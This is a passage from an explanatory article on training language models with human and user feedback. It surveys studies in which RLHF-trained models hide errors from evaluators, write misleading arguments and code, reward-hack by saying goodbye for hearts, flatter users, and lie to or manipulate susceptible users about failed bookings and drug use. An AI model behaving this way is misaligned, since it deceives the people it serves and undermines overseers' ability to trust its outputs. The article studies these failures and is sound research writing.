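| R1: thousands of edited examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| + reinforcement learning, mainly on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| + a larger round of fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| + reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

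All the figures are percentages. R1 started from the same pre-trained model as R1-Zero. After training on the first examples, it followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was worse at mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the loss to the small number of examples. It also argues that solutions written by people can hold a model back because people tend to leave out their checking and second thoughts. The table fits that argument but can't confirm it, since R1's mathematics scores recovered after more training of both kinds.

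People had a smaller part in R1 than in InstructGPT. They rewrote some of R1-Zero's solutions in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The larger round of fine-tuning used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had another of its models judge pairs of answers, and kept 66,000 pairs. It trained a separate reward model for safety on single answers labelled safe or unsafe, which is a form of approval feedback.

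DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. It also excluded mathematical proofs from the training problems because their correctness was hard to determine. For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, it still used human annotation to create examples and kept reinforcement learning short.

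### What people still contribute in 2026

Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning remains common in 2026 and has spread beyond text. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) examined ten technical reports, published between April 2025 and April 2026, on leading image-generation systems and found both steps in all ten. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls RLHF the dominant way to make pre-trained language models fit human goals and values.

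But a developer can now follow the whole sequence without collecting any new human judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, uses an existing open reward model for its RLHF stage. It uses only the prompts from a well-known collection of human comparisons, not the choices people made. Any human judgement in that stage comes from what the reward model learned earlier.

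Cost is a strong reason to have language models generate and judge comparisons. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the price of a human comparison at $1.30, based on an earlier project, and that of a synthetic one at one or two cents. At those prices, $400 would buy about 300 human comparisons or, for general requests, about 39,000 synthetic ones. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first on the winning answers as demonstrations and then on the pairs with DPO.

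For general requests, two of the three models did better with human data than with synthetic data, but only at a budget of $13,000. For summaries, human data did worse even at that budget. One model's summaries beat the reference summaries 59% of the time after training on human data and 72% after training on synthetic data. Splitting the $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

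These were small models, and another language model judged the results. It agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other, but that check covered only 50 answers per task. The results don't show how much human work the largest developers still pay for, or whether they should stop. The model that wrote the synthetic answers had already had supervised fine-tuning, and the low price of those answers leaves out the cost of that training. Synthetic data also stopped helping after a few hundred dollars had been spent on it, whereas on general requests the models trained on human comparisons kept improving as the budget grew. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the synthetic data stopped helping because every example came from one small model and one judge.

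## When people approve of what only looks right

In 2017 OpenAI used people's choices between video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators. They preferred those clips, so training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth.

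The evaluators had answered honestly. But approval and comparison both reward what evaluators believe is good, so a policy can raise its reward either by doing the task or by changing what they believe.

Suppose a chatbot can answer questions in two ways. The plain method is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are obvious. The smooth method is right only 50% of the time, but confident explanations hide most of its mistakes.

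| Out of 100 answers | Plain method | Smooth method |
|---|---|---|
| Right and approved | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong but approved | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong and rejected | 20 | 10 |
| Total approved | 80 | 90 |

If each approval is worth 1, the plain method earns 0.8 per answer and the smooth method 0.9, so reinforcement learning moves the policy towards the smooth method. Comparisons have the same effect. If an evaluator sees one answer of each kind, picks the one that looks right, and tosses a coin if both or neither do, she will choose the smooth answer 55% of the time.

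Collecting more feedback doesn't help, because a thousand evaluators who overlook the same mistakes will produce the same percentages. What matters is the share of the smooth method's wrong answers that they catch. If that share is c, they approve

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − c)

of its answers. This falls below 0.8 only if c is more than 40%, and in the table they catch 20%. Nothing here requires a system that intends to deceive anyone. The algorithm only has to try both methods and reinforce the one that people approve more often.

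Evaluators can miss an error because they didn't see the evidence, as with the robot hand, or because they saw it and misjudged it. White lines helped with the hand, but showing people more helps little when they already have a long text and can't find the mistake in it.

### Evidence the evaluator never sees

When a chatbot searches the web, its user can press thumbs up or down without having seen the pages it read. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF learns from such judgements.

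In their model, the evaluator sees only part of what happened, such as a log file. She forms a belief about the rest and estimates the total reward of each trajectory. Her choices between trajectories follow the noisy-choice formula, applied to these estimates. Standard RLHF assumes she saw everything, so even with unlimited comparisons, it learns how good each trajectory looks to her and trains the policy to look as good as possible.

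Let J be a policy's true average reward and J_obs its average reward as she estimates it. Then

J_obs = J + overestimation − underestimation

where the last two terms are the average amounts by which she overrates and underrates what the policy does. Now compare the policy that looks best with the one that really is best. If the first has a higher J_obs but a lower J, the difference between its overestimation and its underestimation must be larger. So she must overrate it more, underrate it less, or both.

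Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means sacrificing real performance to make a good impression. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, instead of taking 15 minutes and using the rest to plan the next step. They prove that a policy that is best by RLHF's standard but not in reality must show at least one of the two. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and it also applies to DPO.

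One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads the log. It can install a program normally, install it with a command that discards error messages, or skip it. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed. With invented values, let a success be worth 10, a failure with an error message −4, a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to repair, and skipping the program 0. The true averages are

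normal installation: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3

errors discarded: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2

If the log doesn't mention the program, the assistant may have skipped it or hidden a failure. An evaluator who puts the probability of a hidden failure at 10% values such a log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. To her, discarding errors appears to be worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 4.7

so training teaches the assistant to discard them. It would stop doing so only if she thought that silence meant a hidden failure more than two-thirds of the time. Lang and colleagues ran simulations of this example with different levels of suspicion, and the policy switched exactly where their theory predicted.

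Suspicion can also do harm. In a second example, a successful installation normally writes nothing to the log. An evaluator who distrusts an empty log teaches the assistant to produce long logs that she would rather not read.

If designers know what the evaluator can't see, they can build that knowledge into the training algorithm, but doing so doesn't always solve the problem. In the first example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant discarded error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function that gives an enormous reward for succeeding with errors discarded can fit her choices perfectly, just as several goals could explain the same walk home in inverse reinforcement learning. In the second example, however, her choices contain enough information to identify what she wants.

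Lang and colleagues tested four simulated cases. Ordinary RLHF learned a wrong policy in all four. A version that was given the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. They supplied the beliefs as a table of probabilities, which nobody has for a real person. An approximate table might be enough, since they also prove that small errors in it cause only small errors in the inferred rewards, provided that the evaluator's choices leave no ambiguity of the kind described above.

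Another option is to let evaluators see more. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many low-effort judgements based on partial information with a few high-effort ones based on full information. They also suggest letting evaluators question the system about what it did, but this requires a way to get truthful answers.

### Errors in plain view

People also miss errors when nothing is hidden. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an OpenAI experiment in which paid writers summarised one aspect of a text, then wrote a second summary with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other evaluators had the full text, roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long, and no time limit. They had to list every fault they could find, reading only as much as they needed. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time.

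With a catch rate of 27%, evaluators would still approve 86.5% of the smooth method's answers in the example above, and training would still favour that method. But people planted these flaws on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show whether RLHF produces such errors by itself.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested that in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, and then trained both further with reinforcement learning. The reading model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In one version, its reward model had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and in another, from comparisons made by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people judge anonymous chatbots. The programming model earned a reward if its program passed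 the two simplest tests for the problem, to imitate the evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

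| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | Mistaken verdicts, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena comparisons | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

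The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three versions. In the first, readers choosing between two answers ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so neither group had become lazier.

Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to notice. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and the quotations and statistics it made up were more convincing. The programming model's code became tangled and hard to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. In one case, the program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the evaluator's first one. The later program passed only 26.8% of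 the full set but passed every test the evaluator wrote.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This supports their view that the flawed reward, rather than RLHF itself, caused the problem.

### A disputed experiment

Wen and colleagues described their training as a standard RLHF procedure. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* disputes this, based on Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's inspection of the code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage.

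The policy therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so the policy could only guess and argue well for its guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The researchers then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer language model that could handle the length, and had it reason before it answered. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

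Wen and colleagues said that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check a long text in the time they have. This is true of many evaluators, but the ones in the experiment could at least look at the passage. The reward model had less information than the people it was meant to imitate, so missing information, the problem Lang and colleagues studied, probably contributed as much to the reading results as human misjudgement did.

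The criticism doesn't undermine the finding that people approved more wrong answers after training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study and reran only the version with Chatbot Arena comparisons. They write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if similar faults explained most of the programming result. The experiment therefore shows that training against a judge who can't check the facts can produce answers that mislead people who are able to check them. It doesn't show that RLHF with complete information would do the same, and the corrected version suggests that accuracy can rise a great deal when the reward model can detect it.

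Other evidence links higher ratings with less careful language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured the effect of RLHF on an AI assistant. The share of its answers with full marks rose to more than 80%, but it also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on users' feedback has made deployed products misleading, a problem closely related to sycophancy.

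### Pointing out the error

It is usually easier to confirm a mistake that someone else has pointed out than to find it yourself. Model-written critiques rely on this. A language model lists possible faults in an answer, and the evaluator checks the list before giving her verdict. She doesn't have to trust the model, because she can compare each criticism with the answer.

Saunders and colleagues trained a model to critique summaries by behaviour cloning on critiques that people had written. Evaluators who saw up to eight of its critiques found a deliberately planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. When they evaluated ordinary summaries written by the model itself, they found fault with 78% with help and 54% without, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Evaluators took only slightly longer with help. They also didn't seem to accept the model's critiques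 uncritically, since the writers of the flawed summaries judged 71% of the assisted evaluators' criticisms valid, compared with 73% when evaluators worked alone.

If these rates applied to the earlier example, critiques would reverse the result. With a catch rate of 45%, evaluators would approve 77.5% of the smooth method's answers, just below the plain method's 80%. But training would then favour whatever mistakes the critiques missed. Saunders and colleagues did not train a policy on the judgements of assisted evaluators, so their experiment doesn't show how long the advantage would last.

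A model that points out flaws can help people judge answers, and that help would last if the critic improved as fast as the model writing the answers. Saunders and colleagues found some support for this. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but they were also better at finding the faults in them. But the models could often tell that an answer was flawed without being able to explain the flaw to a person, and there was no clear sign that this gap shrank as models grew.

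People's expectations are another obstacle. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging an AI system that they knew to be usually but not always right, and concludes that it is hard to give such people useful help. Current chatbots are much more like that system than like a set of deliberately flawed summaries, so the gains of 2022 may overestimate what critiques would achieve today.

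### Letting models argue

An evaluator who sees only criticism may reject good answers, because the critic can be wrong and nobody defends the answer. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides who won. If one model makes up a quotation, its opponent can win by exposing it, and the judge only has to check that quotation. Debate therefore works best if it is harder to defend a false claim than to refute one. A judge who can't solve the problem herself can still decide the debate if she can tell which side has answered the other's objections.

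Recent tests of debate with human judges have had encouraging but modest results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already held strong views. Reading a debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%. Advice from a single AI system lowered it by 1.3%, which suggests that the opposing argument caused the improvement. Even after a debate, their accuracy was only 70.1%.

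*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded judges' beliefs beforehand to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. An apparent improvement on related topics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance. Judges who were very confident after a debate were right more often than the rest, so a training method could give their verdicts more weight.

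Debates take time to read, and RLHF needs tens of thousands of judgements, so another language model would probably have to do most of the judging. The evidence is mixed on whether a weaker model can do this. In the same study, debate significantly helped weaker models in some settings, made little difference in others and reduced their accuracy in a few. In the COVID-19 study, models playing particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, better than the human judges.

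*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines debate as a way to produce training rewards. The judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and its verdict becomes the reward. The conclusion in the title is more favourable than the mixed results for weaker models, perhaps because judging a proposed answer is easier than choosing between two positions. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. For a given difference in strength, debate succeeded most often, but all four became less reliable as the overseen system grew stronger.

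### Splitting the task

Another way to help evaluators is to divide a task into parts small enough for them to judge. An evaluator can't check a summary of a thousand-page inquiry in ten minutes, but she can check a summary of one chapter. A model can learn from her feedback to summarise chapters, and its chapter summaries then help her check the summary of the whole inquiry. Saunders and colleagues trace this approach to several earlier proposals, including iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. All of them assume that the smaller tasks are easier to evaluate than the original.

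The difficulty is that small errors add up. Suppose a task has 50 parts, a model gets each one wrong 5% of the time, and evaluators catch 80% of those mistakes. That leaves a 1% chance of an undetected error in each part, and a chance of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

that at least one part of the finished work is wrong. Some errors also lie between the parts. Every chapter summary may be accurate while the overall summary misses a contradiction between chapters 3 and 40.

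There is less direct evidence on how well splitting tasks protects evaluators from convincing mistakes than there is for critiques. In 2024, Wen and colleagues listed it among the common ways to help evaluators, but noted that most work on such methods, apart from the study by Saunders and colleagues, had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

### Proof by machine

A Lean proof is the extreme case of this division, because a computer checks every step and a confident tone has no effect. If the two methods in the earlier example wrote Lean proofs, the computer would catch all the smooth method's mistakes and accept only 50% of its work, so training would favour the plain method.

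Lean can't check whether the statement it is given is the one people care about. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If the Lean definition accidentally allows any difference of at most 2, every prime counts as its own twin, and Lean would accept the ancient proof that there are infinitely many primes. Somebody who understands the problem has to read the definitions, although these are usually much shorter than the proof.

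On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, some with Lean proofs. *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each family has one main result, more than 200 main results can only be checked by people reading them.

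The first errors came to light within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, assumptions, statements and citations. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the wrong sign, but the Bulgarian site Fakti, in *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* (2026), reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit discovered the problems.

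A reader can easily miss a wrong sign on page 30 of a proof that otherwise reads well, but a complete Lean version of a proof that depends on that sign would not pass. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to turn out correct or repairable. Infobae reports that he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about those without a Lean version.

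The number of failed attempts makes the unchecked results riskier. Suppose, for illustration, that the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote false proofs for the other 3,700. If reviewers without Lean caught 98% of the false proofs, 74 would still get through, and about one in five accepted results would be wrong. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help others estimate how much the selection matters.

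These figures don't establish that OpenAI's model learned to write convincing but false proofs, because OpenAI has not explained how it trained the model, and mathematicians also make sign errors without meaning to mislead. They do show a difficulty in using such proofs for training. A developer can reward a Lean proof automatically, but it needs an expert to judge the others. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

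Experts can also disagree about qualities that no program measures. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calling some of the texts "AI garbage", while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he had looked at were better at citing other people's work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean version could have confirmed that the theorem was true, but he would still have had to work out why.

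## Training chatbots on their users' approval

Unlike an expert, who may need days to judge a long proof, a chatbot's users judge its answers all day for free. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and any of them could rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

Besides cost, another argument for training on these reactions is that they reflect users' own judgements. Paid evaluators follow guidelines written by a developer's researchers, so a model trained on their judgements learns the developer's idea of a good answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that everyday users often have different goals and values, and that they are the people a chatbot is supposed to serve. A user also knows what she meant by her question, while an evaluator has to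 guess.

Most messages get no reaction from users. People react when they feel like it, so some users and some kinds of conversation influence the training much more than others. They also tend to react right away, before they can find out whether the advice was any good.

A user's messages also reveal a lot about her, whereas a model normally has no information about the paid evaluator who will judge its answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can therefore exploit the weaknesses of individual users, but with paid evaluators it can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share.

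### Hearts for Meta AI

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can add a heart to a message by holding a finger on it. About one message in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues, who work at Meta, chose hearts over thumbs up because hearts better predicted whether new users would come back. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is only a correlation, since people who like the chatbot from the start may both send hearts and return.

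The researchers then trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a message would get a heart. They included 100,000 messages with hearts, far more than their natural share, so that the model had enough positive examples. Every other message counted as a negative example, whether the user disliked it or just didn't react.

The reward model scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has turned them down. But across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often real users sent hearts.

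Next, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), learned from paid evaluators' comparisons. The versions differed in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and was trained on the one with the highest score. Meta then ran an A/B test, randomly assigning users to different versions and comparing the results. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

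| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. The true increase with the smaller weight could be anywhere from 1% to 19%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

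Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the models maintained helpfulness and safety, but their results show declines in both. They describe the larger drop in helpfulness as 16%, but the scale's zero is arbitrary, so the percentage means little. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.25 means paid evaluators would choose the original model's answer over the new one's about 56% of the time.

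The new models were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers weren't longer. They asked roughly half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. People often send a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the larger weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. This is reward hacking, because the model had learned to produce endings that tended to get hearts, whether or not the conversation had been useful.

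### The GPT-4o update

A few months earlier, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI had rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version had the more serious fault of being sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they liked to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. It flattered users and, by OpenAI's own account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

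Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Before the release, the results of OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

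The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and how much people used the product. A model trained to get more thumbs up should do well on a test that counts them, so a good result couldn't show whether thumbs up were the right goal. OpenAI only hints at this weakness in its account.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

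OpenAI's update added training on thumbs ratings and also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated these causes. Meta's study gives clearer evidence of cause and effect, because its three models differed only in the weight on hearts, but it did not measure sycophancy.

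### Finding the users who reward bad advice

A model that treats most users well and a few very badly can still have a high average rating. Williams and colleagues tested whether training on user feedback could produce such a model. They had language models play the users because it would be unethical to try this on real people.

The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had already undergone safety training. It talked to simulated users, who gave thumbs up or down. The researchers trained it on these ratings with KTO, let the new version talk to more users, and repeated the process. In some conversations, users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal. In others, they asked about politics, wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked the chatbot to book a ticket. The booking tool always failed, and the users couldn't see the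 error.

At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and theft, and telling people that their failed bookings had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then tested a more realistic mix of users, in which only some rewarded encouragement and the rest preferred honest advice. Short backgrounds described the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the backgrounds no longer described the first group as gullible, so it could identify them from other clues.

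Training on users' approval rewards a model for treating users differently. Suppose 2 users in 100 approve only of encouragement and the other 98 approve only of honest advice. A model would please 2 users by encouraging everyone and 98 by being honest with everyone, but it would please all 100 if it could tell the two groups apart and give each what it approves of.

Williams and colleagues also tried two safeguards. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot learned the subtler trick of talking users out of the booking instead of lying about it, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

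Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding the safety data improved some scores without making the model much safer.

These experiments show what training can do when users reward bad advice, but not how many real users would reward it, or whether a chatbot could identify them from their messages. The simulated users rewarded it because the researchers had instructed the models playing them to do so. Real users also give feedback much less often than simulated ones. If 2% of users are susceptible and react to one message in a thousand, a developer would get one such reaction per 50,000 messages. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may still get enough of these reactions for training to have the same effect.

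Some evidence comes from real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of them work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, replace her moral judgement or lead her to act against her values. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's belief that others are persecuting her.

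Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds got thumbs up more often than average. Training on these ratings could therefore reinforce such conversations, even if the risk isn't why users liked them.

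### How a small preference grows

The users in these simulations strongly favoured bad advice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a much weaker preference for agreement can also have a large effect.

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as in OpenAI's work on summaries. If training finds the best possible policy under that penalty, the policy is

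π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

where π₀ is the original model, r is the reward for answer y to question x, and β is the weight of the penalty. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose a user asks a question and mentions a false belief. The original model agrees with her 10% of the time and corrects her 90% of the time. If every agreeable answer gets 0.2 more reward than every correction,

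new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(0.2 / β)

With β = 0.1, the odds of agreeing are (0.1 / 0.9) × e² ≈ 0.82, so the model now agrees about 45% of the time. A reward difference of 0.2 is small. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model learns it when evaluators choose the agreeable answer in only 55% of comparisons.

| Penalty weight β | Agreement if agreeing earns 0.2 more | Agreement if correcting earns 0.2 more |
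|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 0.2% |

The last column shows that the same process can also reduce sycophancy. Training amplifies whichever kind of answer gets the higher reward, and does so more when the penalty is weaker. If the original model never agreed with false beliefs, training would have no such agreement to amplify.

In practice, answers of the same kind get different rewards, and a few very high rewards can determine which kind becomes more common. Suppose all corrections get a reward of 0, while nine in ten agreeable answers get −0.1 and the tenth, which is especially charming, gets 0.4. Agreeable answers then score lower on average than corrections. Yet training with β = 0.1 raises the share of agreeable answers from 10% to 39%, and nearly all of these are charming ones.

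The theory assumes that training finds the best policy exactly. When Shapira and colleagues trace the reward back to people's choices, they also assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit any pattern in them. Real training meets none of these assumptions.

They therefore tested publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or objection, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeable answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers also had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeable answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

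Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that the bias may be strongest when people judge answers to their own questions, as users always do when they give a thumbs up. They reason that someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that shares it.

### Where the agreement comes from

Many measures of sycophancy count how often a model agrees with its user, but agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only agreement with claims that call for correction or doubt. A language model grades the answers, and its grades matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of a sample of 299 answers.

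The researchers applied this grader to three public collections of human comparisons to check whether people preferred the more or the less agreeable answer.

| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors trying out chatbots | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
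| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining cases, the two answers were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They see this as evidence against the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

The amplification formula makes a weak preference less reassuring. Excluding ties, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, more than the 55% that was enough in the earlier example. Much of that agreement was with true claims, but a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not train any models on the comparisons.

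The large gap for invalid moral and personal claims in Chatbot Arena also fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own questions. But the three collections differ in many other ways, including the instructions people received and the models they compared.

Replacing people with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading rules for twenty values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Claude's instructions did not mention sycophancy, yet its rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one small model on rules that emphasised it and another on rules that emphasised its opposite.

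The first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases and the second in 36.9%. The difference is modest, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. With values chosen at random, either group could have the higher rate.

The largest effect the researchers measured required no further training. Many chatbots now keep notes about a user and add them to the model's input. When the researchers placed a paragraph about the user directly before the user's question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. It rose in every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else made little difference.

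The users and their messages were artificial, so these figures don't show how often deployed chatbots agree inappropriately. But they suggest that a chatbot trained without any user feedback could still become more sycophantic as it collects information about its users. OpenAI also reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

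### Do people prefer flattery?
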